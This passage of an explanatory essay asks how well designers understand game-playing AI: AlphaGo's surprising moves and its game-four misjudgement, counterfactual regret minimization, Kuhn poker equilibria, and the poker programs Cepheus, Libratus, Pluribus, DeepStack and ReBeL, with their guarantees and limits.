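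KataGo's main developer, a strong amateur player, doubted that any practical explanation in words could pass. The likely continuations after move 37 are not complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the shapes they lead to will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and neither people nor programs can settle that by calculation alone. Professionals may have a better feel for such moves now, but the developer thinks this comes mostly from practice with Go programs rather than from reasons they could state. If so, they might find the right move on a new board without being able to explain why it was right.

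Even a good explanation of move 37 in Go terms might not be the reason AlphaGo played it. Fan Hui could be right about the links between the stones while the value network was responding to something else. The designers could have checked this without looking inside the network, by altering the position so that the links no longer worked and seeing whether the network's estimate fell. A single result wouldn't prove much, but a consistent pattern over many positions would be some evidence that the players' explanation also applied to the program.

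### Move 78

By the fourth game Lee had lost the match, and he was behind again. With move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre, inside an area that AlphaGo seemed to control. Gu Li, a leading Chinese player, called it a divine move. The team looked up the probability that the policy network had given the move and found that it was 0.007%, or about one in 14,000. Google's summary rounds this to one in 10,000, the same figure as for move 37.

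AlphaGo replied badly. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016) quotes a tweet in which Hassabis placed the mistake at move 79 but wrote that AlphaGo "only came to that realisation on around move 87". Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* reports that he later explained that by AlphaGo's thinking he meant the value network's output. So for several moves, the designers were seeing an estimate that wrongly showed AlphaGo doing well.

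In the film, as the team tries to work out what is happening, someone asks whether anything strange has occurred, and a colleague says everything looks normal. The search had gone 95 moves deep. One team member remembers seeing that AlphaGo had somehow become "crazy", but not realising why. In the records, a bad judgement by the value network looks the same as a good one, whereas a crash or a programming error might have left a trace.

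The 0.007% probability does not explain the loss. It could explain a mistake at move 77, because the search would have spent very little time on such an unlikely reply. But by move 79 Lee's stone was on the board, and the program could spend all its time on how to answer it.

Huang discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden University that June. According to Go players in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016), his slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. Either the answer lay too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network had a weakness because its training set contained too few similar positions. Huang added on the slide that the latest version had fixed the problem anyway. One forum member who watched the talk gathered that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program more.

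These are sensible guesses, and they show that the designers knew where to look. But more training could have fixed either fault, so the team solved the problem without confirming which one AlphaGo had. When the value network memorised the results of human games, by contrast, they worked out the cause first and chose a remedy to suit it.

Human players have gaps of this kind too. In the London Review of Books (2016), Paul Taylor described Lee's move 78 as an apparently inexplicable intuition. According to a member of the team, Lee said it was the only move. That is hardly more informative than saying that move 37 had the most visits, and AlphaGo's records list the alternatives far more completely than Lee could from memory. If AlphaGo is opaque, Lee probably is too, at least when he plays his best moves. But Lee has no designers, so nobody argues that he is safe because his designers understand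 him.

The fifth game is less famous, but it shows the limits of the designers' understanding more clearly. Early on, AlphaGo played a move that looked to Redmond like the mistake in game four. The team spent the rest of the game afraid that the program was misjudging the position again, and learned only near the end that its high estimate had been right. One of them admits in the film that "none of us know Go well enough" to judge what AlphaGo is doing. Although the designers had access to every number, they couldn't tell during the game whether the high estimate was correct or wrong, as it had been in game four.

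### Does surprise show ignorance?

Move 37 surprised AlphaGo's designers, but that doesn't show that they didn't understand it, as people often argue. Deep Blue's makers wrote most of its evaluation by hand, but it searched some 200 million positions a second, according to MIT Technology Review's *Best of 2015* (2015). A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to check what Deep Blue searched in one second. Its makers could therefore easily have been as surprised by a move as anyone in the audience, and their surprise would show only that they couldn't do the calculation themselves.

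Surprise also depends on who is watching. According to a well-known account, Deep Blue once unsettled Kasparov with a move it had picked at random, so there was no deep reason for him to find. Players who have spent years with programs like KataGo are less likely to be shocked by a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but being used to such moves doesn't help them understand what the weights in AlphaGo's value network represent.

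A better test is whether the designers can explain a surprising move afterward, with the full record and unlimited time. One of Deep Blue's engineers could follow the chosen line to its last position, look up the score there and break it down into the features that people had written. The engineer could also predict which way the score would move if a particular feature counted for more. An AlphaGo engineer who follows a line to its last position finds a number from the value network and the result of a rollout. Breaking down the network's number produces millions of smaller numbers that nobody has attached a meaning to.

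This still doesn't prove that no explanation exists. In 2016 the designers had a match to run, few tools for studying networks and, by their own admission, not enough skill at Go. A stronger test of opacity would be to show pairs of positions that differ by one stone to people who have studied the value network and to good Go players who have never seen it, and ask which position the network rates higher, and why. If the first group did no better than the second, studying the network would have taught them little about how it judges positions. If they did much better, and gave reasons that held up on new positions, it would hardly matter that move 37 had once surprised them.

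DeepMind doesn't seem to have tried anything like this during the match, so the best evidence that AlphaGo was opaque to its designers is what Silver found when he looked for an explanation. He had access to the whole program, but he reported how unlikely a human would have been to play the move, not what about the position led the value network to rate it highly.

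## How do poker programs compute a strategy, and what is guaranteed?

The value network was the part of AlphaGo that its designers couldn't explain. Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus (a later program for six players) contain no neural networks. Their strategies are tables that give the probability of each action in each situation. All three compute these probabilities with an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Unlike AlphaGo's training, CFR has a theorem about the result it produces. The theorem is easiest to follow in a game small enough to solve by hand.

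### A poker game with three cards

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, published in 1950 by the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn, reduces poker to two players and three cards. Later papers usually call the cards the Jack, Queen and King. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds. After a check, the second player can also check or bet, and if they bet, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. A player can lose at most two chips in a hand.

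A first player who holds the Jack can't tell whether the opponent has the Queen or the King. These two deals belong to the same information set, a set of situations that a player cannot tell apart, and a strategy has to give each action the same probability in both. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) counts 12 information sets in Kuhn poker, six for each player. Two-player limit hold'em, the game that Cepheus plays, has about 319 trillion, according to *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007), the paper that introduced CFR.

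### How regret changes a strategy

The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player earned, with everyone else's choices held fixed. In Neller and Lanctot's example, a player loses a dollar by choosing rock against paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won a dollar, so its regret is 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the player then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets, which gives paper a probability of 1/3 and scissors 2/3.

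Poker players act several times in a hand and don't know the opponent's cards, so CFR needs a value for each action a at each information set I. It uses the counterfactual value

v(I, a) = Σ π(h) × u(h, a)

The sum runs over every situation h in the information set. The term u(h, a) is the average payoff if the player takes action a there and both players follow their current strategies afterwards. The weight π(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to h, assuming the player always takes the actions that lead there. That assumption is why the value is called counterfactual, and it lets the program evaluate situations that its current strategy avoids. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2018) shows that the weights are proportional to the probability of each hand the opponent might hold, so they also reflect what the player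 can infer about the hidden cards.

The regret for an action is

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I)

where v(I) is the average of the action values under the current probabilities. If R(I, a) is the sum of these regrets over all iterations so far, regret matching gives

next probability of a = R⁺(I, a) ÷ Σ R⁺(I, b)

Here R⁺ means R with negative totals replaced by zero, and the sum covers all available actions b. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

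One iteration of CFR does the following at every information set of both players:

1. It sets the current probabilities by regret matching.
2. It goes through the possible deals and lines of betting and works out the value of each action.
3. It adds each action's regret to the running total.
4. It adds the current probabilities to a running average, weighted by how likely the player's own actions were to lead there.

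All totals start at zero, so both players at first choose every action half the time. If the first player holds the Jack and opens with a bet, the opponent folds half the time, which wins the first player one chip, and calls half the time, which loses the first player two. Betting is therefore worth −0.5. If the first player checks, the opponent also checks half the time and wins one chip with the higher card. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and the first player is equally likely to fold and lose one chip or call and lose two. Checking is therefore worth −1.25. The current strategy earns the average of the two, −0.875, so betting has a regret of 0.375 and checking has a regret of −0.375.

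| Iteration | Probability of betting the Jack | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | | | |

(The table leaves out the one-in-three chance of receiving the Jack, which multiplies every value equally and doesn't affect the probabilities.)

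In the second iteration the first player always bluffs. But the second player also learned in the first iteration to call with the Queen and King, so the bluff now loses two chips every time. Checking would have lost only one, because the first player has learned to fold the Jack to a bet. The regret for checking rises by 1, and the bluffing probability falls to 37.5%.

The probabilities can swing like this for a long time, but the average strategy over all iterations settles down. Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR. After three iterations, the average probability of bluffing with the Jack is 62.5%, which is still far too high.

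### What the theorem promises

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues relate regret to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's winnings are always the other's losses. If each player's average regret is below ε, the two average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε, meaning neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching.

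If the first player has earned u per hand on average, the second has earned −u. Let b₁ be the most the first player could earn per hand against the second player's average strategy, and b₂ the most the second could earn against the first's. Low regret means that b₁ − u and b₂ + u are both below ε. Adding them cancels u, so b₁ + b₂ is below 2ε. If the game is worth V to the first player at equilibrium, b₁ is at least V and b₂ is at least −V, so neither can exceed its equilibrium value by more than 2ε.

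Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at that player's information sets. A program can therefore work on each information set separately. With regret matching, average regret after T iterations is at most

range of payoffs × number of information sets × √(number of actions) ÷ √T

In Kuhn poker the bound is 4 × 6 × √2 ÷ √T, or about 34 ÷ √T. After 100 iterations it is 3.4 chips, which is useless because nobody can lose more than two in a hand. Actual runs do much better. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 100 iterations reduce exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain, from 0.4583 chips per hand for random play to 0.0082. The theorem shows that CFR's exploitability will eventually approach zero, but the designers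 have to measure a finished strategy to know how good it is.

### Why bluff with the worst card?

Kuhn found every equilibrium of the three-card game. In the table below, α is the probability that the first player opens with a bluff, and it can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α; folds to a bet after checking | Folds to a bet; bets after a check with probability 1/3 |
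| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3 | Calls a bet with probability 1/3; checks after a check |
| King | Bets with probability 3α; calls a bet after checking | Always bets or calls |

The first player bets the Jack a third as often as the King. So when an opponent with the Queen faces a bet, the first player has the Jack one time in four. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so the opponent can't gain by calling more often or less often.

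The bluffs are there to make the King more profitable. Suppose a first player always bets the King, calls with the Queen two times in three, and varies only the bluffing. Against the best reply, the results are:

| Probability of bluffing with the Jack | First player's average result per hand |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1/9 |
| 1/3 | −1/18 |
| 1 | −5/18 |

If the first player never bluffs with the Jack, the opponent folds the Queen to every bet, and the first player wins only one chip with the King. But an opponent who faces constant bluffs always calls with the Queen, and the first player then loses two chips with every Jack. Bluffing a third of the time is best, although the first player still loses on average. At equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1 chip with the Jack and 1/3 with the Queen, and wins 7/6 with the King, for an overall loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought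 it plausible that the disadvantage comes from having to act first.

Against an equilibrium opponent, a bluff with the Jack is by itself no better than checking and giving up, since both lose exactly one chip on average. The bluff wins one chip if the opponent folds a Queen, and loses two if the opponent calls with a Queen or has the King.

Kuhn also worked out how the size of the bet determines whether a player should bluff, and his results would be hard to guess from general advice about poker. If the bet is larger than the ante (the chip each player puts in at the start) but less than twice as large, the first player should never bluff, though the second still should. At twice the ante, neither player should bluff and the game is even.

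### Many equilibria

At α = 0, the first player never bluffs and always opens by checking the King, waiting for a bet. At α = 1/3, the player always bets the King and bluffs with a third of the Jacks. The two strategies are very different, but both lose exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against a perfect opponent. The theorem guarantees that CFR's average strategy approaches an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one.

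In practice, which equilibrium a program finds depends on the algorithm. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) ran several solving methods on Kuhn poker from the same starting point. CFR+, the improved version of CFR that Cepheus uses, bluffed with 6.8% of Jacks. Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method behind a program that plays the board game Stratego, bluffed with 18%. The runs involved no random sampling, so repeating one gave the same answer. But changing the starting strategy for Regularized Nash Dynamics moved its bluffing frequency between 8% and 18%, and every result was an exact equilibrium. In a follow-up, *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), Leal varied how strongly that method pulls towards a reference strategy, and the frequency moved between 17.9% and 18.9%.

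Leal could not explain why CFR+ reaches the particular solution it does, even though the algorithm was completely known and the game had only 12 information sets. When Leal replaced regret matching with a step that gives every action some probability, the results became more extreme. This counts against the common explanation that regret matching favours more extreme strategies because it ignores actions with negative regret.

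The choice of equilibrium strategy makes no difference against a perfect opponent, and only a small one against opponents who fold or call too often. Leal found a difference of at most 0.018 chips per hand in Kuhn poker, about a third of what the first player loses at equilibrium. In *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker*, Goykhman (2018) studied a simplified game devised by John von Neumann. CFR found one of the second player's many equilibrium strategies, apparently at random. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful strategies, usually found the one that gained the most from the first player's mistakes.

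### Cepheus

In January 2015 Bowling's group at Alberta announced that Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means the rules fix the size of each bet. Each player combines two private cards with up to five shared cards. The players bet before any shared cards appear and again after each new batch.

The group used CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin had discovered the year before. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls him a "hobbyist scientist". CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration, updates the players in turn, and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In the Jack example, the reset alone would have lowered the bluffing probability in the third iteration from 37.5% to 27%, because the regret for checking would have risen from zero instead of −0.375. The computation ran on 4,800 processors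 for 68 days.

*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives Cepheus's exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. According to Zinkevich and colleagues, it takes more than a million hands to be 95% certain that a player with an advantage of 10 thousandths will be ahead. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the precision. Confirming a perfect opponent's advantage over Cepheus would therefore take more than 100 million hands, or 57 years of nonstop play at 200 hands an hour, which is a good reason to call the game "essentially" solved.

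The proof behind CFR+ had a gap. The standard link between regret and equilibrium assumes that both players update together, but in CFR+ they take turns. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) cites an example in which taking turns gives both players zero regret but still leaves a highly exploitable strategy. The paper then repairs the proof by showing that each CFR+ update improves the strategy, and recovers the original bound. The gap did not affect Cepheus's result, because its exploitability was calculated from the best possible reply to the finished strategy. The designers could therefore know how good the strategy was even though the explanation of why the algorithm had found it was incomplete.

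### Solving a smaller game instead

Cepheus covers every situation in its game, but most poker programs before and since have started from a simplified version of theirs, called an abstraction. Programmers group similar hands into buckets, and the program treats all the hands in a bucket alike. If the rules allow bets of any size, programmers also restrict the program to a few sizes.

The 2007 CFR program split the possible hands into ten buckets in each betting round, which cut limit hold'em from 319 trillion information sets to 57 million. After two billion iterations, a best-responding opponent confined to the same simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet (which equals the big blind) per hand. Zinkevich and colleagues warned that this figure didn't cover opponents who could tell apart hands that the program grouped together. At the time, nobody could calculate the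 exploitability of such a strategy in the full game.

Their own matches show how much difference this makes. A version with five buckets per round had an exploitability of 3.4 thousandths in its simplified game. In full hold'em, it lost 20 thousandths per hand to the version with ten buckets, which was not designed to exploit it. Its exploitability in the full game was therefore at least five times the figure measured in the simplified game. The algorithm had worked exactly as the theorem says, but the theorem's guarantee covered only the simplified game.

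Better buckets would reduce the error, but it isn't obvious how to find them. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* points out that people often design abstractions partly by hand, that these abstractions may miss strategically important details, and that a good abstraction depends on already knowing the equilibrium.

### Libratus

Libratus plays heads-up no-limit hold'em, in which a player can bet any amount up to all the chips they have. Abstraction cuts this enormous game to about 10^12 information sets, according to Nebel and Mattmüller's *Game Theory*. Libratus has three modules:

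1. Before the match, a version of CFR that samples parts of the game solved a simplified version of no-limit hold'em. The result is a complete strategy called the blueprint.
2. In the later rounds of a hand, the program solves the part of the game it has reached again, in more detail. If the opponent bets an amount that the blueprint doesn't cover, the new calculation includes it.
3. Between days of play, the program looked at which bet sizes the opponents had used most, and worked out replies for some of the gaps in the blueprint.

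The second module may find a strategy that looks good from the current position onwards but gives the opponent a reason to play differently earlier in the game. To prevent this, the solver adds an imaginary choice for each hand the opponent might hold. The opponent can either take the payoff expected under the blueprint or play on against the new strategy. If the opponent can do better by playing on, the new strategy concedes more to that hand than the blueprint does. Li and Huang (2026) explain in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that a theorem for two-player zero-sum games guarantees that this kind of re-solving never makes a program more exploitable than its blueprint.

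Under this guarantee, the final strategy can still have a large weakness if the blueprint has that weakness in the full game. Libratus therefore has a weaker guarantee than Cepheus, even though it plays a harder game.

The evidence from the match is strong but of a different kind. Libratus's winnings come to about $14.70 a hand. With a big blind of $100, this is the 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand that int8's *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Poker AI* reports. Libratus finished ahead of each of the four professionals individually. This shows that it was better than those four players over those 20 days, but a best-responding opponent might still have found a way to beat it. (Later tests of no-limit programs did find weaknesses.)

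### Pluribus and six players

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Like Libratus, it computes a blueprint in advance and re-solves parts of the game during play. But Li and Huang write that its re-solving is heuristic, with no proof that it is safe, and the theorem about equilibrium doesn't apply to Pluribus either.

One reason is the averaging. With two players, regret measures how well a player could have done against a single opponent, which can be worked out from that opponent's average strategy. With three players, it also matters what the two opponents did at the same time. They may both have been aggressive in some iterations and both cautious in others. Averaging their strategies separately loses this pattern, so low regret no longer shows that the averages form an equilibrium. Gibson (2013) described the theory for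 more than two players as less well understood, even though CFR had already produced winning programs in three-player competitions. Gibson proved a weaker result, that regret minimization eliminates certain strategies that are always worse than some alternative.

Even an exact equilibrium would protect a player less at a table of six than in a two-player game. It guarantees that nobody gains by deviating alone, but it doesn't limit what a player loses when others change their strategies. Three-player Kuhn poker, a game with four cards, has a known family of equilibria in which the second player always loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. That player can shift winnings between the other two by changing a single probability, and all three remain in equilibrium. The first player's losses therefore depend on a choice that doesn't affect the second player's own result. This can't happen with two players,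 because an opponent who stops playing the equilibrium can't make things worse for someone who keeps to it. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls even this small game "far from trivial to analyze".

Li and Huang measured how often re-solving increases the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone in small three-player games. Re-solving without any safeguard raised this amount noticeably in 80% of updates in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc poker, a slightly larger toy game. The method with the imaginary choice, which is safe in two-player games, still raised it noticeably in 29% of updates in Kuhn and 2% in Leduc.

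They then proved an upper limit on the increase, which a program can calculate after each update. If the limit is too high, the program keeps its blueprint. This check blocked every harmful update in their tests and still let through 86% of the updates from the standard method in Leduc poker. In a six-player game, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the re-solving. This is progress, but it came seven years after Pluribus, and it only limits how much worse a strategy can get than the blueprint. It doesn't measure how good the blueprint is or how much a player could lose to several opponents at once.

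When Pluribus beat professionals, its designers knew that it worked but had no proof that it was hard to exploit. In this respect, Pluribus is closer to AlphaGo than to Cepheus.

### What a bound on losses tells the designers

Cepheus's designers know that it will lose no more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average against any opponent, even one who has memorised its entire strategy and has unlimited time to study it. AlphaGo's designers never had such a guarantee. Cepheus could still have a fault like the one Lee Sedol found in AlphaGo in their fourth game, but only if the fault loses very little on average.

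The bound still allows bad decisions. Suppose Cepheus makes a mistake that loses 20 big blinds, in a situation that no opponent can bring about more than once in 100,000 hands. This adds only 0.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand to its exploitability, well within the measured total. The bound is also a poor guide to how much Cepheus will win. A player who notices that an opponent folds too often can win more by bluffing more, but an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt.

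The bound also doesn't give a reason for any single action. When a first player in Kuhn poker holds the Jack, betting and checking both lose one chip on average against an equilibrium opponent, and a random number decides between them. The reason for bluffing at a certain rate is to make it costly for the opponent to fold every Queen. Anyone can follow that reason in a game with three cards, but it is much less clear whether people could do the same for the strategy of a program like Cepheus. Even in Kuhn poker, the reason only partly explains the rate, because a solver that had settled on a different equilibrium with the same guarantee might never have bet the Jack.

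## Can anyone explain the poker strategies that result?

Anyone with the file containing Cepheus's table can look up how often the program raises with a particular hand after particular betting. Nothing in the table corresponds to AlphaGo's value network.

The file is too large for a person to read in full, though. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) quotes Cepheus's makers, who needed 6 terabytes to store the average strategy during the computation. Reading that much at one byte a second would take about 190,000 years.

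The strategy is too long to read, but it is hard to understand because its entries, unlike those in a telephone directory, don't make sense by themselves. The right way to play one hand depends on how the player would have played every other hand they might hold. Poker players call those possible hands, with their probabilities, a range.

### Why the worst card bets

Ganzfried and Yusuf describe a game small enough to show this. Two players each put $0.50 into the pot and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first player can bet nothing or up to $3, in steps of ten cents. The second player calls or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

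At equilibrium, the first player never bets with cards 3 to 6. With each card from 7 up, the player always bets a fixed amount specific to that card, and with the two worst cards the player sometimes bluffs by betting one of those amounts.

| Bet | Strong card that always bets this | How often card 1 bets this | How often card 2 bets this | Share of these bets that are bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
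| $0.10 | 7 | 9.1% | 0 | 8% |
| $0.30 | 8 | 0 | 23.1% | 19% |
| $0.60 | 9 | 26.6% | 10.9% | 27% |
| $1.80 | 10 | 64.3% | 0 | 39% |

The first player bets $1.80 with the 1 exactly 64.3% of the time because this makes calling and folding equally good for an opponent holding a 5. The first player must have either the 10, with which they always bet $1.80, or the 1, so the chance of a bluff is 0.643 ÷ 1.643, or 39%. Calling wins $2.80 against the 1 and loses $1.80 against the 10, which averages out to zero, the same as folding. As in Kuhn poker, the opponent could profit by calling if the first player bluffed more often, and could safely fold if they bluffed less.

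So how the first player plays the 10 explains the 64.3%. The answer changes with the deal, even when the card and the rules stay the same. If the first player can hold only a 1 or a 10, with equal probability, and the opponent always has a middling card, the first player should bet the full $3 with a 1 three times in four.

This arithmetic explains the total amount of bluffing at each bet size better than it explains any single entry. Bluffs at $0.60 must add up to 37.5%, with 26.6% coming from card 1 and 10.9% from card 2. Card 1 could supply the full 37.5% if card 2's 10.9% moved to $1.80 and replaced the same amount of bluffing with card 1 there. An opponent with a 5 would face the same odds, so there may be no particular reason for the 26.6%.

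In hold'em, a player can have more than a thousand different two-card hands, and later cards change how strong each hand is. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial solver, a program that computes approximate equilibrium strategies. The player holds a ten and a nine, and the first three shared cards are an eight, a six and a five. The player has bet and the opponent has raised. The solver calls 63% of the time, raises again 37% of the time and never folds.

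A good player can explain that folding would be wrong because a seven would complete the best possible straight, and a ten or a nine would make a pair. It is much harder to explain why the solver raises 37% of the time and not 20%. As with the Jack in Kuhn poker, both actions earn practically the same, so the hand itself gives no reason to prefer either. The percentage helps balance all the hands that raise in this situation, most of which have their own percentages.

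Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* (2019) explains that in poker the best strategy for one situation depends on the strategy for the whole game, whereas a chess player can solve an endgame without knowing anything about openings. When Pluribus searches during play, it therefore works out how it would play every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has. Its designers can record that whole calculation, but the record of a single decision contains a strategy for more than a thousand hands.

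### Play that surprised professionals

Pluribus learned without any human games, so its strategy is an independent check on the advice that players give each other. The strategy matched some of that advice, including the general view that it is a mistake to "limp", or enter a hand by merely matching the big blind. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), Pluribus tried limping early in its self-play and gradually stopped, except when it was in the small blind, where a player has already put in half the big blind.

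Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than the professionals it beat. A player makes a donk bet by calling in one betting round and then opening the betting in the next, which usually means betting into the opponent who was the aggressor. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) explains that most players regard this as a weak move that makes little strategic sense.

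Brown and Sandholm report the difference but don't explain it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Let's read superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* suggested that professionals may avoid donk bets because the bets are hard to balance and gain little even when done perfectly, or that Pluribus may have found a better reason to make them that people would struggle to see. The commenter looked for a discussion of actual hands that would settle the question but found none.

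The designers could have tested the first suggestion by removing donk bets from the program's options, computing a new strategy and playing the two versions against each other. A small difference in results would suggest that professionals lose little by keeping their game simple. The test wouldn't explain which hands a player should make the bet with, or why.

Bet sizes were another surprise. Michael Gagliano, one of the professionals, told the university that Pluribus made "several plays that humans simply are not making at all", especially in how much it bet. Libratus had also mixed more bet sizes than its opponents. Sandholm and Brown said in *Science AMA Series*, a Reddit question-and-answer session about Libratus, that people usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot. The variety partly reflects the designers' choices, since they gave Pluribus between one and 14 sizes to consider,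 depending on the situation. CFR then worked out how often to use each size with each hand.

Darren Elias, another of the professionals, thought the program's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. He said people try to do the same, but most can't randomise perfectly and consistently. If he is right, the players already understood the principle behind much of Pluribus's play but lacked the right probabilities and the ability to stick to them.

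Winning also doesn't show that each unusual habit was correct. In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus. After an adjustment for luck, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. This is reasonable evidence that its strategy as a whole was better than theirs, but a program could make donk bets too often and still win at that rate. Nobody has measured Pluribus's exploitability, so nobody can put an upper limit on how much such a habit might lose.

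Vitalab's *Superhuman AI For Multiplayer Poker* (2019) emphasises that Pluribus has no neural networks. The designers could inspect everything in the program, but they still had no published explanation for one of its most noticeable habits. A system can evidently be hard to explain without a neural network, although adding one makes it harder.

### Programs that add neural networks

DeepStack, which Bowling's group at Alberta built with researchers in Prague, plays two-player no-limit hold'em without storing a complete strategy. Each time it acts, it uses CFR to solve the part of the game just ahead, picks an action at random using the resulting probabilities, and discards the solution. It keeps only its own range and a list of what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand.

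DeepStack doesn't have time to solve the game to the end, so it stops after the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. The network takes the size of the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and estimates how much each possible hand is worth to each player. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls this the program's intuition, or "a gut feeling". Bowling told Lindemann, in *Artificial Intelligence System Wins at Poker*, that the network learns from millions of solved situations and can then evaluate ones it has never seen, as human intuition does.

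DeepStack has one network for the second betting round, after three shared cards are dealt, and another for the third, after a fourth is dealt. The team trained the third-round network on 10 million randomly generated situations that they had solved. They then used it to help solve a million second-round situations, and trained the second-round network on those. Errors in the third-round network could therefore pass into the second-round network. Each network has seven hidden layers of 500 units and about 3.5 million weights, slightly fewer than AlphaGo's policy network.

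These networks make DeepStack harder to inspect than Cepheus. Cepheus calculated the regrets behind each entry in its table from payoffs set by the rules of poker, so a patient engineer could in principle trace an entry back to those payoffs. In DeepStack, most such traces end at a network's estimates. DeepStack also has no finished strategy to look up. To find out how it would play a hand, someone has to run it from the start of that hand, because its calculations depend on its earlier decisions. Bowling told Scientific American that DeepStack is probably closer to how people play, since they don't work out every situation in advance either. That may be true, but it doesn't make DeepStack easier to explain, because people often can't explain their intuitions.

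The guarantee also gets weaker. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability stays below

k₁ε + k₂ ÷ √T

where ε is a limit on the error in the network's values, T is the number of CFR iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More computing reduces the second term but not the first. The team could measure the network's error on examples, but not for every combination of ranges and cards. And to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which, as they acknowledge, means that the theorem no longer applies.

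So they relied on tests. DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand. The team also tested it against local best response, a fairly simple program that is given the probability of each action its opponent might take and looks for profitable replies. Local best response had won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of four poker programs based on abstraction, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack, it lost more than 0.35 big blinds per hand. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large weaknesses of those programs, but a more sophisticated attack might still find others.

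ReBeL, a poker program from Facebook, is closer to AlphaZero, because it uses search and self-play to train its networks. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to explain why AlphaZero's method doesn't work in poker. In this version, any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice earns zero on average, so a program can't find these proportions just by comparing the values of the three choices. The proportions still matter, because a player who chose each a third of the time would lose an average of a third of a point per round to someone who always played rock.

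ReBeL therefore evaluates what both players could infer about each other's cards, as well as the visible situation. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. A situation then includes 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might have. A "move" consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

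A Go player can look at a board and judge who is ahead before seeing the estimate from AlphaGo's network. Few people could do that with 104 probabilities, so it is hard even to notice an odd estimate.

ReBeL also needs much less poker knowledge from its designers than DeepStack, which used hand-made features and training situations that experts had helped to choose. Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's training to learning Go from stones placed at random on the board. ReBeL learns from situations that arise in its own play. As with AlphaGo Zero, removing the hand-made parts also removed some of the parts that people could name. ReBeL beat a top professional, and Brown and colleagues proved that its method converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, but the proof doesn't show how close a particular trained network has come to one.

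Other researchers have replaced CFR's tables with neural networks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, train one network to estimate a version of the running regret totals and another to estimate the average strategy. Updating one total in a table doesn't change the others, but adjusting a network for one situation can change its estimates for many more. This lets the program handle situations it has never sampled, but it also means that a strange probability may come from training on quite different hands.

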